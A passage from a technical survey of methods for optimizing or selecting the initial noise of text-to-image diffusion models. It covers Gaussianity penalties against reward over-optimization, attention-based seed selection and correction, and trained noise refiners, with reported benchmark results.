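An array of 16,384 ones also has length 128, and so does a checkerboard of +1 and −1. Sorting a real noise array from lowest to highest preserves its length and every value but produces a smooth ramp. All three arrays score as practically perfect noise under $K$.

It also can't repair them. The gradient of $K$ is

$$\nabla K(z) = \Big(\frac{d-1}{\lVert z\rVert^2} - 1\Big)\,z$$

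which points along $z$ itself, so following it makes the array longer or shorter and leaves its pattern alone. Hwang, Kim and Sung (2025), in *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models*, confirmed this with FLUX. They started from a checkerboard latent and applied different penalties without any reward. After 10,000 steps with the norm penalty, the checkerboard was still strong. Two other penalties that depend only on the array's values, one on the mean and variance and one on how heavy the tails are, did no better.

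### DNO's tests on blocks of entries

Tang and colleagues added a stricter safeguard to Direct Noise Optimization (DNO). It divides the noise into $m$ blocks of $k$ numbers, $z_1,\dots,z_m$, and computes two quantities that should be close to zero:

$$M_1 = \Big\lVert \frac1m\sum_i z_i \Big\rVert, \qquad M_2 = \Big\lVert \frac1m\sum_i z_i z_i^\top - I \Big\rVert$$

$M_1$ measures how far the average block is from zero. $M_2$ measures how far the variances are from 1 and the correlations within a block are from 0. Concentration inequalities, which are theorems about how rarely averages of random numbers stray from their expected values, limit the probability that genuine noise has values this large:

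$$p_1 = \min\big\{2e^{-mM_1^2/2k},\,1\big\}, \qquad p_2 = \min\Big\{2e^{-\frac m2\left(\max\{\sqrt{1+M_2}-1-\sqrt{k/m},\,0\}\right)^2},\,1\Big\}$$

The default is $k=2$, which divides a 16,384-number array into 8,192 pairs. For the array of ones, $M_1 = \sqrt2$ and $p_1$ is about $e^{-4096}$. The array of zeros passes the first test but fails the second, with $M_2 = 1$ and $p_2$ about $e^{-650}$.

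Shuffling the entries of Gaussian noise gives equally good Gaussian noise, so the tests should hold in any order. DNO therefore averages the results over 100 random shuffles and maximizes

$$r\big(G(z)\big) + \gamma\,\text{average}\big[\log p_1 + \log p_2\big]$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty.

Tang and colleagues chose rewards that contradict the prompt in order to provoke failures. They asked Stable Diffusion 1.5 for black animals while rewarding bright pixels, and for white animals while rewarding dark ones. Without the penalty, a black duck turned blue after about 20 steps, when the probability bound was already close to zero, and white after 50. With the penalty, the reward rose slightly more slowly, but the images matched the prompt better throughout, according to both CLIPScore and a vision-language model. Some of these images showed an animal of the right colour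 against a completely white or black background, which Stable Diffusion otherwise has trouble producing.

Brightness may be an especially easy case for this penalty. In older models, the average of the noise influences the image's brightness, so shifting that average is an easy way to raise the reward, and $M_1$ measures that shift. The penalty made less difference when the reward was the aesthetic predictor, HPSv2 or PickScore, where the noise drifted more slowly even without it. Still, when DNO maximized the aesthetic score, the penalty kept HPSv2 and PickScore from falling and did not significantly affect speed.

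### Penalties on the spectrum

The penalty of Hwang and colleagues uses the Fourier transform to measure the strength of each wave in the array. In Gaussian noise, the average strength is the same at all frequencies. This is equivalent to having no correlation between cells at any distance, because the squared strengths are the Fourier transform of the array's correlations with shifted copies of itself.

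For Gaussian noise, the strength of a wave, suitably scaled, averages $\sqrt\pi/2 \approx 0.886$ but varies a lot. Pushing every wave to the same strength would therefore make the spectrum unnaturally even. Hwang and colleagues instead average the strengths in groups of 16 and penalize each group's average for differing from 0.875. They also add penalties on the mean and variance of the array's values.

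In the checkerboard test, this combination produced a noise-like latent and a clean image. DNO's penalty left visible structure and unnatural textures, and took about 50 times as long. In a second test, Hwang and colleagues maximized the aesthetic score for 500 steps. Without a penalty, the HPSv2 and ImageReward scores fell steadily as the aesthetic score rose, and the images became cartoonish. With the new penalty, all three scores were higher than with any of the older penalties.

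Both DNO and Hwang and colleagues' method shuffle the array before testing it. Averaged over all possible shuffles, the penalty depends only on which numbers the array contains, not on their order, so a sorted array gets the same penalty as the noise it came from. Neither paper discusses this drawback. On a two-valued checkerboard, the averaged penalty has one gradient for all the light cells and another for all the dark ones, so following it would preserve the pattern. The pattern can break up only because each step uses a limited number of random shuffles, which adds random errors to the gradient. This fits Hwang and colleagues' report that a low penalty doesn't guarantee that an array is Gaussian.

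### Projecting the noise instead of penalizing it

A penalty competes with the reward, and a strong enough reward can outweigh it. Hwang and Sung (2026), in *Gradient Preconditioning for Efficient and Reliable Reward-Guided Generation*, replaced the penalty with a fixed requirement, applied to the array in its original order. They divide the Fourier coefficients $y_j$ into blocks of 16 neighbouring frequencies and require every block to satisfy

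$$\sum_j |y_j| = 16\cdot\frac{\sqrt\pi}{2}, \qquad \sum_j |y_j|^2 = 16$$

These are the values that Gaussian noise has on average. They limit any single $|y_j|^2$ to about 7.2, whereas the array of ones puts its entire total of 8,192 into one coefficient. At every step, the program replaces the reward's gradient with the nearest array that meets the requirement, and does the same to the noise after updating it. A formula gives the nearest array directly, so this takes 0.04% of the running time. Gaussian noise already nearly meets the requirement. In a million random draws, the cosine of the angle between the noise and its corrected version never fell below 0.988.

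Hwang and Sung maximized the aesthetic score of one-step FLUX-schnell images and compared runs in which PickScore had not fallen noticeably:

| Safeguard | Steps | Aesthetic | PickScore | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimization | 0 | 5.99 | 0.219 | – |
| Norm penalty (ReNO) | 200 | 7.06 | 0.219 | 232 s |
| Block tests (DNO) | 200 | 7.02 | 0.218 | 255 s |
| Spectral penalty (2025) | 200 | 7.13 | 0.220 | 236 s |
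| Projection | 60 | 7.12 | 0.220 | 70 s |
| Projection | 200 | 8.91 | 0.220 | 232 s |

Projection made the search much faster and did not reduce variety across 1,125 images. Keeping the noise in distribution also prevented visible damage in these runs. But the aesthetic score rose by almost three points while PickScore, which was trained on people's choices, barely changed, so the results don't show that people would like the images better.

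Real noise varies from block to block, so requiring exact averages everywhere distorts it slightly. Hwang, Min and colleagues (2026), in *NoiseTilt*, change only statistics that fall outside the range expected in 99.99% of random draws, which leaves genuine noise practically untouched. They use this correction to turn the reward's gradient into a noise-like array $w$, and mix it into the fresh noise $\xi$ that a stochastic sampler adds at each step:

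$$\xi' = \sqrt{\rho}\;w + \sqrt{1-\rho}\;\xi$$

The coefficient $\rho$ controls how strongly the reward steers the image. With FLUX, a single 25-step run raised the aesthetic score from 6.03 to 7.45, while the best competing method reached 7.14 with 500 function evaluations. The count leaves out the backward passes needed for the gradients. The FLUX run also improved all four scores not used in the optimization, with ImageReward rising from 1.05 to 1.26.

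### Is noise-like noise enough?

Eyring and colleagues argued in 2024 that images from a well-calibrated one-step model with frozen weights should not show reward hacking as long as the noise stays near the distribution the model was trained on. They illustrated this by rewarding one colour channel and penalizing the other two. The car in the picture changed colour first, then the background, but the image never became a solid block of colour. As further safeguards, their method, ReNO, limits the number of optimization steps and combines several rewards.

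Calibration is a limited safeguard because it describes only random draws. A calibrated model produces strange images as rarely as they occur in its training data, but some ordinary noise arrays still lead to them. An optimizer doesn't draw at random, so if the reward model overrates a certain kind of strange image, the gradient can lead the optimizer to an array that produces one and still passes every test for Gaussian noise.

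Passing such tests one array at a time also says little about a method's output as a whole. A method could return almost the same array for every request, and each one would look like noise. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* addresses this by limiting the KL divergence between the distribution of all its corrected arrays and the standard Gaussian. It aims for the distribution

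$$p^\star(z) \propto p_0(z)\,e^{R(z)/\lambda}$$

where $p_0$ is the Gaussian density and $R$ the reward. High-reward noise becomes more common, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the distribution closer to the original. The exact divergence is too hard to compute, so the method uses an upper bound that it can calculate from the size of its corrections.

### MIRA's objection

Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *MIRA*, reject penalties on the noise altogether. Their central proposition is that closeness between two noise arrays does not imply closeness between the images they produce. The proof uses a simplified sampler, $x_{t-1} = \theta x_t + \varepsilon_t$, where $\theta$ is a number greater than 1 and $\varepsilon_t$ is fresh noise with variance $\sigma^2$. Starting from $z_1$ or $z_2$, the results after $T$ steps are two Gaussian distributions with a KL divergence of

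$$\frac{\theta^{2T}(\theta^2-1)}{2\sigma^2(\theta^{2T}-1)}\,(z_1-z_2)^2$$

Since $\theta$ can be arbitrarily large, no single bound holds for every model. But for any given model, the factor in front is a fixed number, close to $(\theta^2-1)/2\sigma^2$ after many steps, and the distributions become similar as the arrays approach each other. Zhai and colleagues also show real images that differ markedly after a tiny change to the noise, although Song and colleagues found that nearby arrays usually give related images.

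The proposition also concerns the distance between the optimized noise and the array it started from, which is a different kind of closeness from the one in ReNO's argument. ReNO's and DNO's penalties don't depend on that distance. They measure whether the array resembles a draw from the Gaussian, and an array can move 181 units, the usual distance between two independent draws, and still be typical. Even a proof that close arrays can give very different images would therefore not refute ReNO's argument, and the evidence against it has to come from experiments.

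MIRA aims to keep the distribution of images close to what the starting noise $z_0$ would have produced. The intended penalty is the KL divergence between the two image distributions. That is too hard to compute, so Zhai and colleagues replace it with a sum over the sampling steps:

$$L = -r(x_0) + \beta\,(S_0 - S), \qquad S = \sum_t \sigma_t^2\,\lVert s(x_t)\rVert^2$$

The *score* $s$ is the direction in which a partly denoised image becomes more probable, and $\sigma_t^2$ is the variance of the noise added at step $t$. $S_0$ is the same sum for the run that started from $z_0$, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each update generates an image, computes $L$, and changes the noise to reduce $L$.

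This sum probably doesn't measure how far the images have drifted. The program computes $S_0$ once and treats it as a constant, so the penalty's gradient only pushes $S$ upwards, without comparing the new image with the old one. The derivation defines the score as $s = -(x_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t^2$, where $\mu_t$ is the sampler's result before it adds noise. Since the sampler sets $x_t = \mu_t + \sigma_t\xi_t$, each term of $S$ equals $\lVert\xi_t\rVert^2$, the squared length of the added noise. Taken literally, MIRA's penalty is another penalty on the noise. If a program instead takes the score from the network's noise estimate, $S$ depends on the size of those estimates. Zhai and colleagues acknowledge that how closely the sum follows the true divergence still needs formal analysis.

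### How MIRA performed

The experiments may still show that the method works. Zhai and colleagues ran MIRA and DNO, with DNO's penalty switched on, for 50 iterations on Stable Diffusion 1.5 to maximize the aesthetic score for 45 animal prompts. In a study with 100 volunteers and at most 50 images, the volunteers then saw pairs of images in random order and chose the one they would rather receive for the prompt. If they had no preference, each method got half a point. The volunteers preferred MIRA in 80.3% of comparisons.

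Two further studies used the first 50 prompts of the HPDv2 dataset and maximized HPSv2. MIRA's win rate was 55.75% against DNO on SDXL and 63.35% against ReNO on SDXL-Turbo. With so few prompts, the narrow win on SDXL could depend on the choice of prompts.

The 80.3% compares images with very different amounts of optimization:

| Method | Aesthetic | Time per image |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 5.37 | 2 s |
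| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 1.6 min |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 5 min |
| DNO | 9.04 | 5 min |

MIRA raised the aesthetic score by less than half as much as best-of-50 and took three times as long. DNO's images scored far higher but often no longer fit the prompt, with a CLIPScore of 23.0 compared with 26.0 for MIRA. In one example, DNO's picture for the prompt "fly" did not show a fly. The study therefore shows that people disliked heavily optimized images, but not that MIRA's penalty is better than stopping DNO early, because no DNO run stopped at an aesthetic score similar to MIRA's. When MIRA and best-of-50 had equal running time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA on 24 of 45 prompts (53%).

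The tests with brightness and darkness rewards are more informative, because MIRA achieved about 85% of DNO's gain on both. GPT-4o preferred MIRA's images in 78% of comparisons for brightness and 64% for darkness. When maximizing darkness, DNO turned a picture of a white cat almost completely black, even though Tang and colleagues had found that DNO's penalty prevented such failures. GPT-4o's instructions probably helped MIRA, since they were to avoid oversaturated or single-colour images and to favour soft, natural light.

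## Using attention maps to choose or correct the noise

The generator's cross-attention maps are available after a single pass through the network, so a program can use them to judge or correct a noise array without waiting to score a finished image. For example, if no image region responds to the word "dog" in the early steps, the finished picture will probably lack a dog.

### Attend-and-Excite

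Chefer, Alaluf and colleagues (2023), in *Attend-and-Excite*, tried to stop Stable Diffusion from leaving out objects. Their method adjusts the latent $x_t$ during the first 25 of 50 sampling steps:

1. Run the network on $x_t$ and average its 16 × 16 cross-attention maps over all layers and heads.
2. Drop the marker for the start of the text, which always attracts a lot of attention. Apply a softmax to the rest, so that the words' weights add up to 1 in each region.
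3. Blur each object word's map slightly and find its highest value.
4. Compute the loss for the word with the lowest peak:

$$L = \max_{s}\Big(1 - \max_{i,j} A_s[i,j]\Big)$$

5. Move the latent against the gradient, $x_t' = x_t - \alpha\,\nabla L$, and continue sampling from there.

Here $A_s[i,j]$ is the weight of object word $s$ in region $(i,j)$. Without the blur, a single region that resembles part of an animal could satisfy the loss. The method stops halfway because later steps no longer move objects.

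One small update per step is sometimes not enough to restore a missing object. The method therefore repeats the update at the start, at step 10 and at step 20, until every object word has a peak attention of at least 0.05, 0.5 and 0.8 respectively.

Chefer and colleagues built a benchmark of 276 prompts that combine two animals, an animal and an object, or two objects, often with colours. In a user study covering 30 prompts, 65 people compared four images from each of four methods and chose the method whose images best matched the prompt. Attend-and-Excite received 91% of the votes for pairs of animals, 78% for an animal with an object, and 77% for pairs of objects. Plain Stable Diffusion received between 2% and 14%.

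With many updates, the method can push the latent out of distribution and make the image incoherent. Chefer and colleagues raise the required peak gradually to reduce this risk. A penalty for leaving the distribution would be hard to design, because nobody has a simple formula for what a half-denoised latent should look like. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2024) also found in *INITNO* that the best step size varied between noise arrays, even for the same prompt.

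*Attention Overlap Is Responsible for The Entity Missing Problem* (Marioriyad, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2024) compared three possible reasons for missing objects: weak attention, attention spread over too wide an area, and overlap between the maps of different objects. Overlap predicted missing objects best, so reducing it may be a better goal than raising the weakest word's peak attention. A loss that pushes the centres of the maps apart raised the success rate by about 7% for two objects and more than 17% for three, compared with the best earlier methods.

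### InitNO's two scores

InitNO (Guo et al.) corrects the noise before sampling begins. Its *cross-attention response score* is the Attend-and-Excite loss computed at the first denoising step. The noise passes if the score is below 0.2, which means every object word has a peak attention value above 0.8.

A second score checks whether two objects are likely to merge. It uses *self-attention*, through which image regions exchange information with each other. A region's self-attention map shows how strongly it draws on every region of the image. For each object word, InitNO finds the region where the word's cross-attention peaks and takes that region's self-attention map. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the maps for two objects, the *self-attention conflict score* is

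$$S_{\text{self}} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} \min\big(B_1[i,j],\,B_2[i,j]\big)}{\sum_{i,j}\big(B_1[i,j]+B_2[i,j]\big)}$$

Each map adds up to 1, so the score is 0 if the maps don't overlap and 0.5 if they are identical. The noise passes if the score is below 0.3. With more than two objects, InitNO averages the score over all pairs.

The following example uses invented numbers for the prompt "a cat and a dog", with four image regions instead of 256 and no blurring:

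| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Noise A:** weight of "cat" | 0.85 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Weight of "dog" | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| Self-attention from the cat's peak | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Self-attention from the dog's peak | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| **Noise B:** weight of "cat" | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Weight of "dog" | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
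| Self-attention from the cat's peak | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Self-attention from the dog's peak | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.10 |

With noise A, attention to "dog" peaks at 0.35, so the response score is 1 − 0.35 = 0.65 and the noise fails. The conflict score is (0.05 + 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.20, which passes. The picture would probably have a cat and no dog.

With noise B, both words have strong peaks, and the response score of 1 − 0.82 = 0.18 passes. But their attention maps cover nearly the same parts of the image, so the conflict score is (0.40 + 0.40 + 0.05 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.45. The model will probably draw one animal with features of both. Attend-and-Excite would not detect this overlap, since its loss depends only on the peaks.

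### Correcting the noise

InitNO doesn't change the random numbers directly. It gives each of them an adjustable mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$, and uses $\mu + \sigma z$ as the noise. For each number, the KL divergence from the standard Gaussian is

$$\tfrac12\big(\mu^2+\sigma^2-1-\log\sigma^2\big)$$

The loss is the sum of the two attention scores and 500 times this divergence. The whole procedure is:

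1. Draw a random array $z$ and set every $\mu$ to 0 and every $\sigma$ to 1.
2. Run one denoising step on $\mu+\sigma z$ and compute both scores.
3. If both are below their thresholds, accept the noise and go to step 6.
4. Otherwise update $\mu$ and $\sigma$ by gradient descent and return to step 2, up to 50 times.
5. If the noise still fails, save it and start again from a new $z$. After five failed rounds, take the saved array with the lowest sum of the two scores.
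6. Generate the image, either in the ordinary way or with Attend-and-Excite.

In the example, noise A starts with a loss of 0.65 + 0.20 = 0.85. Suppose the updates raise the peak for "dog" to 0.83, leave the conflict score at 0.20, and shift the means by a root mean square of 0.02. If the program averages the divergence over the whole array, the penalty is 500 × ½ × 0.02² = 0.10. The loss falls to 0.17 + 0.20 + 0.10 = 0.47, and the noise now passes both tests.

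The weight of 500 makes sense only if the program averages the divergence over the 16,384 numbers. If it summed the divergence instead, shifting every mean by 0.01 would add a penalty of about 410, while the two attention scores together cannot exceed 1.5.

Each number in the array has its own mean, so $\mu+\sigma z$ could become any array, and only the penalty limits how far it moves. With $\sigma$ at 1, the penalty grows with the squared distance between the corrected noise and the original, unlike ReNO's norm penalty. The attention scores can improve by at most 1.5, so a corrected array with a lower loss than the original can be at most about 10 units away from it, a small fraction of the usual distance between two independent arrays. Some arrays may have no good noise that close, which explains why InitNO needs restarts.

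### Does InitNO work?

Guo and colleagues tested InitNO with Stable Diffusion 1.4 on the prompts from Attend-and-Excite, making 64 images per prompt. InitNO's images had higher CLIP similarity to the prompts than those of six other methods. Twelve volunteers with experience in image processing each answered 20 questions, choosing the most attractive and faithful image from the seven methods. InitNO received 63% of the votes, Attend-and-Excite 14% and plain Stable Diffusion 4%.

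InitNO took 18.9 seconds per image on a V100 graphics card, compared with 8.3 seconds for plain Stable Diffusion. In that time a user could generate two ordinary images and keep the better one, but the study didn't include this comparison.

A later test had the opposite result. Zhang, Liu and Hong (2026), in *Boosting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Core Token Attention-Based Seed Selection*, ran InitNO on three prompt sets with the same model. It scored below random seeds on all three sets and all four measures (HPSv2.1, ImageReward, PickScore and CLIP similarity).

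They allowed only 10 updates per round, whereas Guo and colleagues allowed 50. That could explain a lack of improvement, but it doesn't easily explain why the images got worse. The low scores suggest that the updates damaged some images, perhaps because the penalty limits how far the noise moves but doesn't require the change to look like noise. The two studies also used different judges, and reward models may disagree with a small group of volunteers. Neither study counted how often both objects appeared.

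### Choosing seeds by attention

Attention can also guide a choice among random seeds, without any gradients. *Attention-based seed selection* (ABSS), the method of Zhang, Liu and Hong, works as follows:

1. Have a language model pick up to three *core tokens* from the prompt, which are the words for its main subjects.
2. Run 10 seeds for the first 10 of 50 steps.
3. Average each seed's cross-attention maps over layers and heads, and sharpen them so that the strongest word dominates in each region.
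4. Score each seed by the average weight of the core tokens over the whole image.
5. Finish the three seeds with the highest scores.

With $B$ as the set of core tokens and $H \times W$ regions, the score is

$$M = \frac{1}{|B|\,HW}\sum_{s\in B}\sum_{i,j}\tilde A_s[i,j]$$

where $\tilde A_s$ is the sharpened and slightly blurred map for word $s$. This measures how much of the picture the main subjects take up together. Since the words' weights add up to 1 in each region, a seed that gives the whole image to the cat can score as high as one that divides it between the cat and the dog. Attend-and-Excite and InitNO avoid this by looking at the weakest word.

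Selecting and finishing three images takes 10 × 10 + 3 × 40 = 220 function evaluations, or about 73 per image. These are the ImageReward scores on Stable Diffusion 1.4, averaged over three images per prompt:

| Method | DrawBench | InitNO's prompts | Pick-a-Pic | Evaluations per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random seeds | −0.24 | 0.06 | −0.20 | 50 |
| Fixed good seeds | −0.20 | 0.10 | −0.19 | 209 |
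| Attend-and-Excite | −0.20 | 0.13 | −0.20 | 75 |
| InitNO | −0.56 | −0.21 | −0.44 | 100 |
| ABSS | −0.20 | 0.20 | −0.15 | 73 |

ABSS did best on the two-subject prompts from the InitNO study. On DrawBench, it tied with Attend-and-Excite and with fixed seeds chosen for having the best average HPSv2 score on a set of trial prompts.

The figure of 209 evaluations for fixed seeds is misleading because it depends on how often people reuse the seeds. For DrawBench, finding the seeds took 50,000 evaluations, which the study divided among only 300 images. Once someone has made about 2,100 images with the seeds, the average number of evaluations per image is lower than for ABSS. The figures for Attend-and-Excite and InitNO are too low because they leave out the backward passes.

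Random seeds are also a weak baseline because ABSS uses almost 50% more compute. With 200 evaluations, a user could finish four images and discard the worst. If quality is normally distributed and the user can tell which image is worst, the other three will be 0.34 standard deviations better than average. Picking the best three of ten seeds would gain 1.07 standard deviations. ABSS is therefore better only if the correlation between its score and quality, among images for the same prompt, is above about 0.32.

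Selection and correction can work together. Starting Attend-and-Excite from seeds chosen by ABSS raised its ImageReward on InitNO's prompts from 0.13 to 0.31, higher than either method scored alone. InitNO's ImageReward rose only from −0.21 to −0.18.

### How early attention becomes informative

InitNO uses the first denoising step, while ABSS uses the tenth. Cui, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Probe*, measured how much a later step helps. They trained a small network to predict the final image's ImageReward score from the attention maps of SDXL, FLUX.1-dev and Qwen-Image. They measured how well it separated good images from bad ones with the AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. After one of 25 steps, the AUC was only 0.53 to 0.67, depending on the model. It rose to between 0.84 and 0.88 after five steps, and gained little after ten.

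These figures come from 5,000 different prompts, but choosing a seed requires ranking images for the same prompt. Using the network to choose among 10 seeds per prompt raised ImageReward from 0.71 to 0.82 on SDXL, but only from 1.02 to 1.06 on FLUX. The selection took 70 sampling steps, nearly enough to generate three complete images.

A program can also monitor one image at a time and restart with another seed if an object is likely to be missing. Betti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Early Detection in Diffusion Models*, trained a network for this on 45,000 images. The network combines the cross-attention maps with an intermediate step's prediction of the final image to predict which objects will be missing.

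For prompts with four objects, Stable Diffusion 1.4 included all four in only 27% of its images, and Stable Diffusion 2 in 31%. For 80% of the prompts, at least one of 11 seeds produced a complete image. Detecting missing objects early raised the chance of a complete image by 6 to 8 percentage points and cut the time to get one by up to 32%.

### Which errors attention can miss

InitNO's scores are designed to detect missing and merged objects, and can miss other errors. One strong peak for "cat" is enough to pass, whether the picture will contain one cat or four. Swapping the positions of the cat and the dog changes neither the height of the peaks nor their overlap, so "a cat left of a dog" and "a dog left of a cat" get the same scores. A style such as watercolour has no specific location where a peak should appear.

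Checking spatial relations also requires locating the objects. Betti and colleagues added a module that predicts the centre of each object and compares the positions with the prompt. Counting would require distinguishing several attention peaks for the same word. Li and colleagues found differences between seeds' average maps, which suggest that the information needed to do this exists.

Attention methods can still reduce other errors indirectly. Chefer and colleagues found that colours were more often correct when both objects appeared. They argue that in the phrase "a blue cat", the text encoder has already mixed "blue" into the vector for "cat", so strengthening the cat also strengthens its colour. Marioriyad and colleagues report that reducing overlap alone improved colours, positions and counts, which makes sense because an object must appear in the image before its position can be correct.

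Focusing on words other than the main subjects seems to help less. On DrawBench, Zhang, Liu and Hong chose 50 of 100 seeds by attention to adjectives, verbs or core tokens. ImageReward was −0.237 for adjectives, −0.227 for verbs and −0.220 for core tokens, so even the best choice of words made only a small difference.

### Attention in transformer generators

Attend-and-Excite and InitNO were designed for U-Nets, the convolutional networks in older versions of Stable Diffusion. In a U-Net, cross-attention carries information only from the words to the image. FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5 are transformers that put the words and the image regions into one sequence and let every element attend to every other. It is still possible to extract the attention weights from image regions to words, but the words' vectors also change, because they take in information from the image.

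These maps are harder to use. *Exploring Multimodal Diffusion Transformers for Enhanced Prompt-based Image Editing* (2025) reports that they get noisier as the models get larger, especially in the first and last layers. *Detail++* (2025) found speckled noise in FLUX's maps for background words. Extracting complete maps also makes each pass slower, because the models can't use their usual fast attention routines.

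For transformers, ABSS uses the attention weights from a single middle layer. ImageReward on DrawBench rose from 1.04 to 1.13 with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and from 0.71 to 0.73 with FLUX.1, but stayed at 0.81 with Hunyuan-DiT. Selecting seeds by attention therefore works to some extent with transformers. These results don't show that InitNO's losses would also work, because ABSS needs only a rough ranking of seeds, while InitNO needs a gradient that leads to better noise.

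Missing objects are still common in these models. Baek, Lew and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Correcting Concept Omission in Multimodal Diffusion Transformers* that FLUX.1-dev drew every requested object in 81% of images for prompts with two objects and 18% for prompts with six. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal vectors for the prompt's words to detect whether an object would be missing. The best classifier, which used a middle layer at intermediate sampling steps, was right 91% of the time. Classifiers for the early layers did little better than chance. Accuracy was also lower at the early steps, which is a problem for any method that judges the noise after one step.

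Early steps still strongly influence which objects appear. Baek and colleagues took the average difference between the vectors of missing and present objects and added it to the vectors of the requested objects during the first 15 of 30 steps. This strengthens the internal signal that an object is missing, which makes the model draw it more often. The success rate rose from 81% to 92% for two objects and from 18% to 40% for six. The method does not change the initial noise, and it sometimes produces more copies of an object than the prompt specifies.

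## Training a network to supply good noise

Search and gradient methods start from scratch with every image, even if they have already improved thousands of similar ones. A noise refiner is trained once and then needs only one extra pass per image. This is called *amortization*, which means spreading a one-time computation over many later uses. If training takes 100 GPU-hours and the refiner replaces 20 seconds of optimization per image, it makes up for the training time after 18,000 images. The drawback is that a refiner produces only one candidate per image, whereas a search scores several and can keep the best.

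### Learning from pairs of random and improved noise

One way to train a refiner is to give it examples to copy, each consisting of a prompt, a random array and a better array for that prompt. Zhou, Shao and colleagues (2024), in *Golden Noise for Diffusion Models*, made 100,000 of these without a search:

1. Draw a random array $z$ and take one DDIM step with guidance scale $w_1$.
2. Run the same step backwards with a smaller guidance scale $w_2$. This gives a new starting array $z'$.
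3. Generate a complete image from each array and score both with a reward model such as HPSv2.
4. Keep the pair only if the image from $z'$ scores higher by more than a fixed margin.

With equal guidance in both directions, the two steps would almost cancel. With unequal guidance, substituting one DDIM formula into the other gives

$$z' \approx z - k\,(w_1-w_2)\,\big(\varepsilon(z,\text{prompt})-\varepsilon(z)\big)$$

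where $k$ is a positive number that depends only on the noise schedule. The last bracket is the difference that the prompt makes to the network's noise estimate, which is also what classifier-free guidance exaggerates. So $z'$ is the original noise with some extra guidance already applied. The formula is approximate because the network sees slightly different latents on the way forward and the way back.

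The refiner, NPNet, has two branches. One uses the singular value decomposition $z = U\Sigma V^\top$, which splits a matrix into directions ($U$ and $V$) and their strengths ($\Sigma$). Zhou and colleagues noticed that $z$ and $z'$ have nearly the same directions, so this branch keeps them and predicts only new strengths. The other branch is a vision transformer that uses the noise and the prompt's embedding to predict the remaining difference. NPNet adds the two outputs with learned weights, and training reduces the squared error between the sum and $z'$. NPNet lengthens generation time by about 3%.

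Speed alone doesn't justify the network, because computing $z'$ directly also adds little time. It takes about four passes through the generator, on top of the 100 needed for an image with 50 guided steps. Training can add the benefit of the filter, since NPNet learns only from pairs in which the change helped. *Noise-Level Diffusion Guidance* (2025) also refines the starting noise without backpropagation. On Stable Diffusion 1.5, it beat both ordinary noise and InitNO on nearly all measures and ran about four times as fast as InitNO.

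Zhou and colleagues report that NPNet improved SDXL's images on six automatic measures. One of the six is HPSv2, the same kind of model that was used to filter the training pairs, so that result is partly circular. Li (2026), in *Golden RPG*, later ran the published network on SDXL and found a less consistent benefit. On 100 images of scenes with several parts, CLIP similarity to the prompt rose from 0.301 to 0.310. On 200 prompts from T2I-CompBench, it rose from 0.285 to 0.289 for texture and fell by 0.001 to 0.003 for position, colour and shape.

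### Noise that makes guidance unnecessary

*A Noise is Worth Diffusion Guidance* (2024) presents NoiseRefine, a refiner meant to replace classifier-free guidance and save the extra compute that guidance requires. The idea came from inversion, which runs the sampler backwards from an image to noise. Inverting an image made with guidance, but without using guidance in the inversion, gives a noise array that produces roughly the same image when sampled without guidance. The researchers did this for 10,000 prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and found that the recovered arrays differed only slightly from the original noise, mostly at low frequencies.

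Inversion is inexact, so NoiseRefine doesn't use the recovered arrays as training targets. It compares finished latents instead:

1. Draw random noise and generate a latent from it with guidance, in 20 steps.
2. Pass the same noise through the refiner.
3. Generate a latent from the refined noise without guidance, in 10 steps.
4. Adjust the refiner to reduce the squared difference between the two latents.

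The refiner is the generator itself with a *low-rank adapter* (LoRA). A LoRA replaces a frozen weight matrix $W$ with $W + BA$, and training changes only the thin matrices $A$ and $B$. For a 2,000 × 2,000 matrix, a rank of 128 means training 512,000 numbers instead of 4 million.

Step 4 would normally require backpropagation through all ten sampling steps. NoiseRefine avoids this by treating the network's noise estimates as constants. Each sampling step then only rescales the latent, so the gradient at each cell of the noise is proportional to the error at the same cell of the finished latent. The researchers justify the shortcut by showing that the network's Jacobian is close to a multiple of the identity matrix at most steps. This approximation can't be accurate for the whole sampler, which amplifies low frequencies more than high ones. But in their test, the shortcut converged faster than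 the full gradient and gave sharper images.

They trained on 50,000 guided images, keeping only those with an aesthetic score above 6. These are the results for Stable Diffusion 2.1 with 20 steps:

| Starting noise | Guidance | FID | ImageReward on DrawBench | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | No | 42.71 | −1.40 | 1.36 s |
| Refined | No | 11.39 | −0.29 | 1.50 s |
| Random | Yes | 13.38 | −0.02 | 2.59 s |

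Refined noise recovered about 80% of guidance's benefit on ImageReward and took 42% less time. Its better FID may be partly due to the training data, since the FID test and 20,000 of the training images both used captions from MS-COCO. It may also be partly because guidance reduces variety. In a study with 45 people and 30 pairs of images, participants saw little difference between the two methods, choosing the refined-noise image 54% of the time for quality and 52% for fit to the prompt.

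To find out what the refiner adds, the researchers replaced one frequency band of ordinary noise at a time with the same band of refined noise. Only the lowest tenth of the frequency range mattered, and the lowest 3% of the range was enough to produce the image that the refined noise would have given. The added signal is weak, but it lies in the low frequencies, where the sampler is most sensitive.

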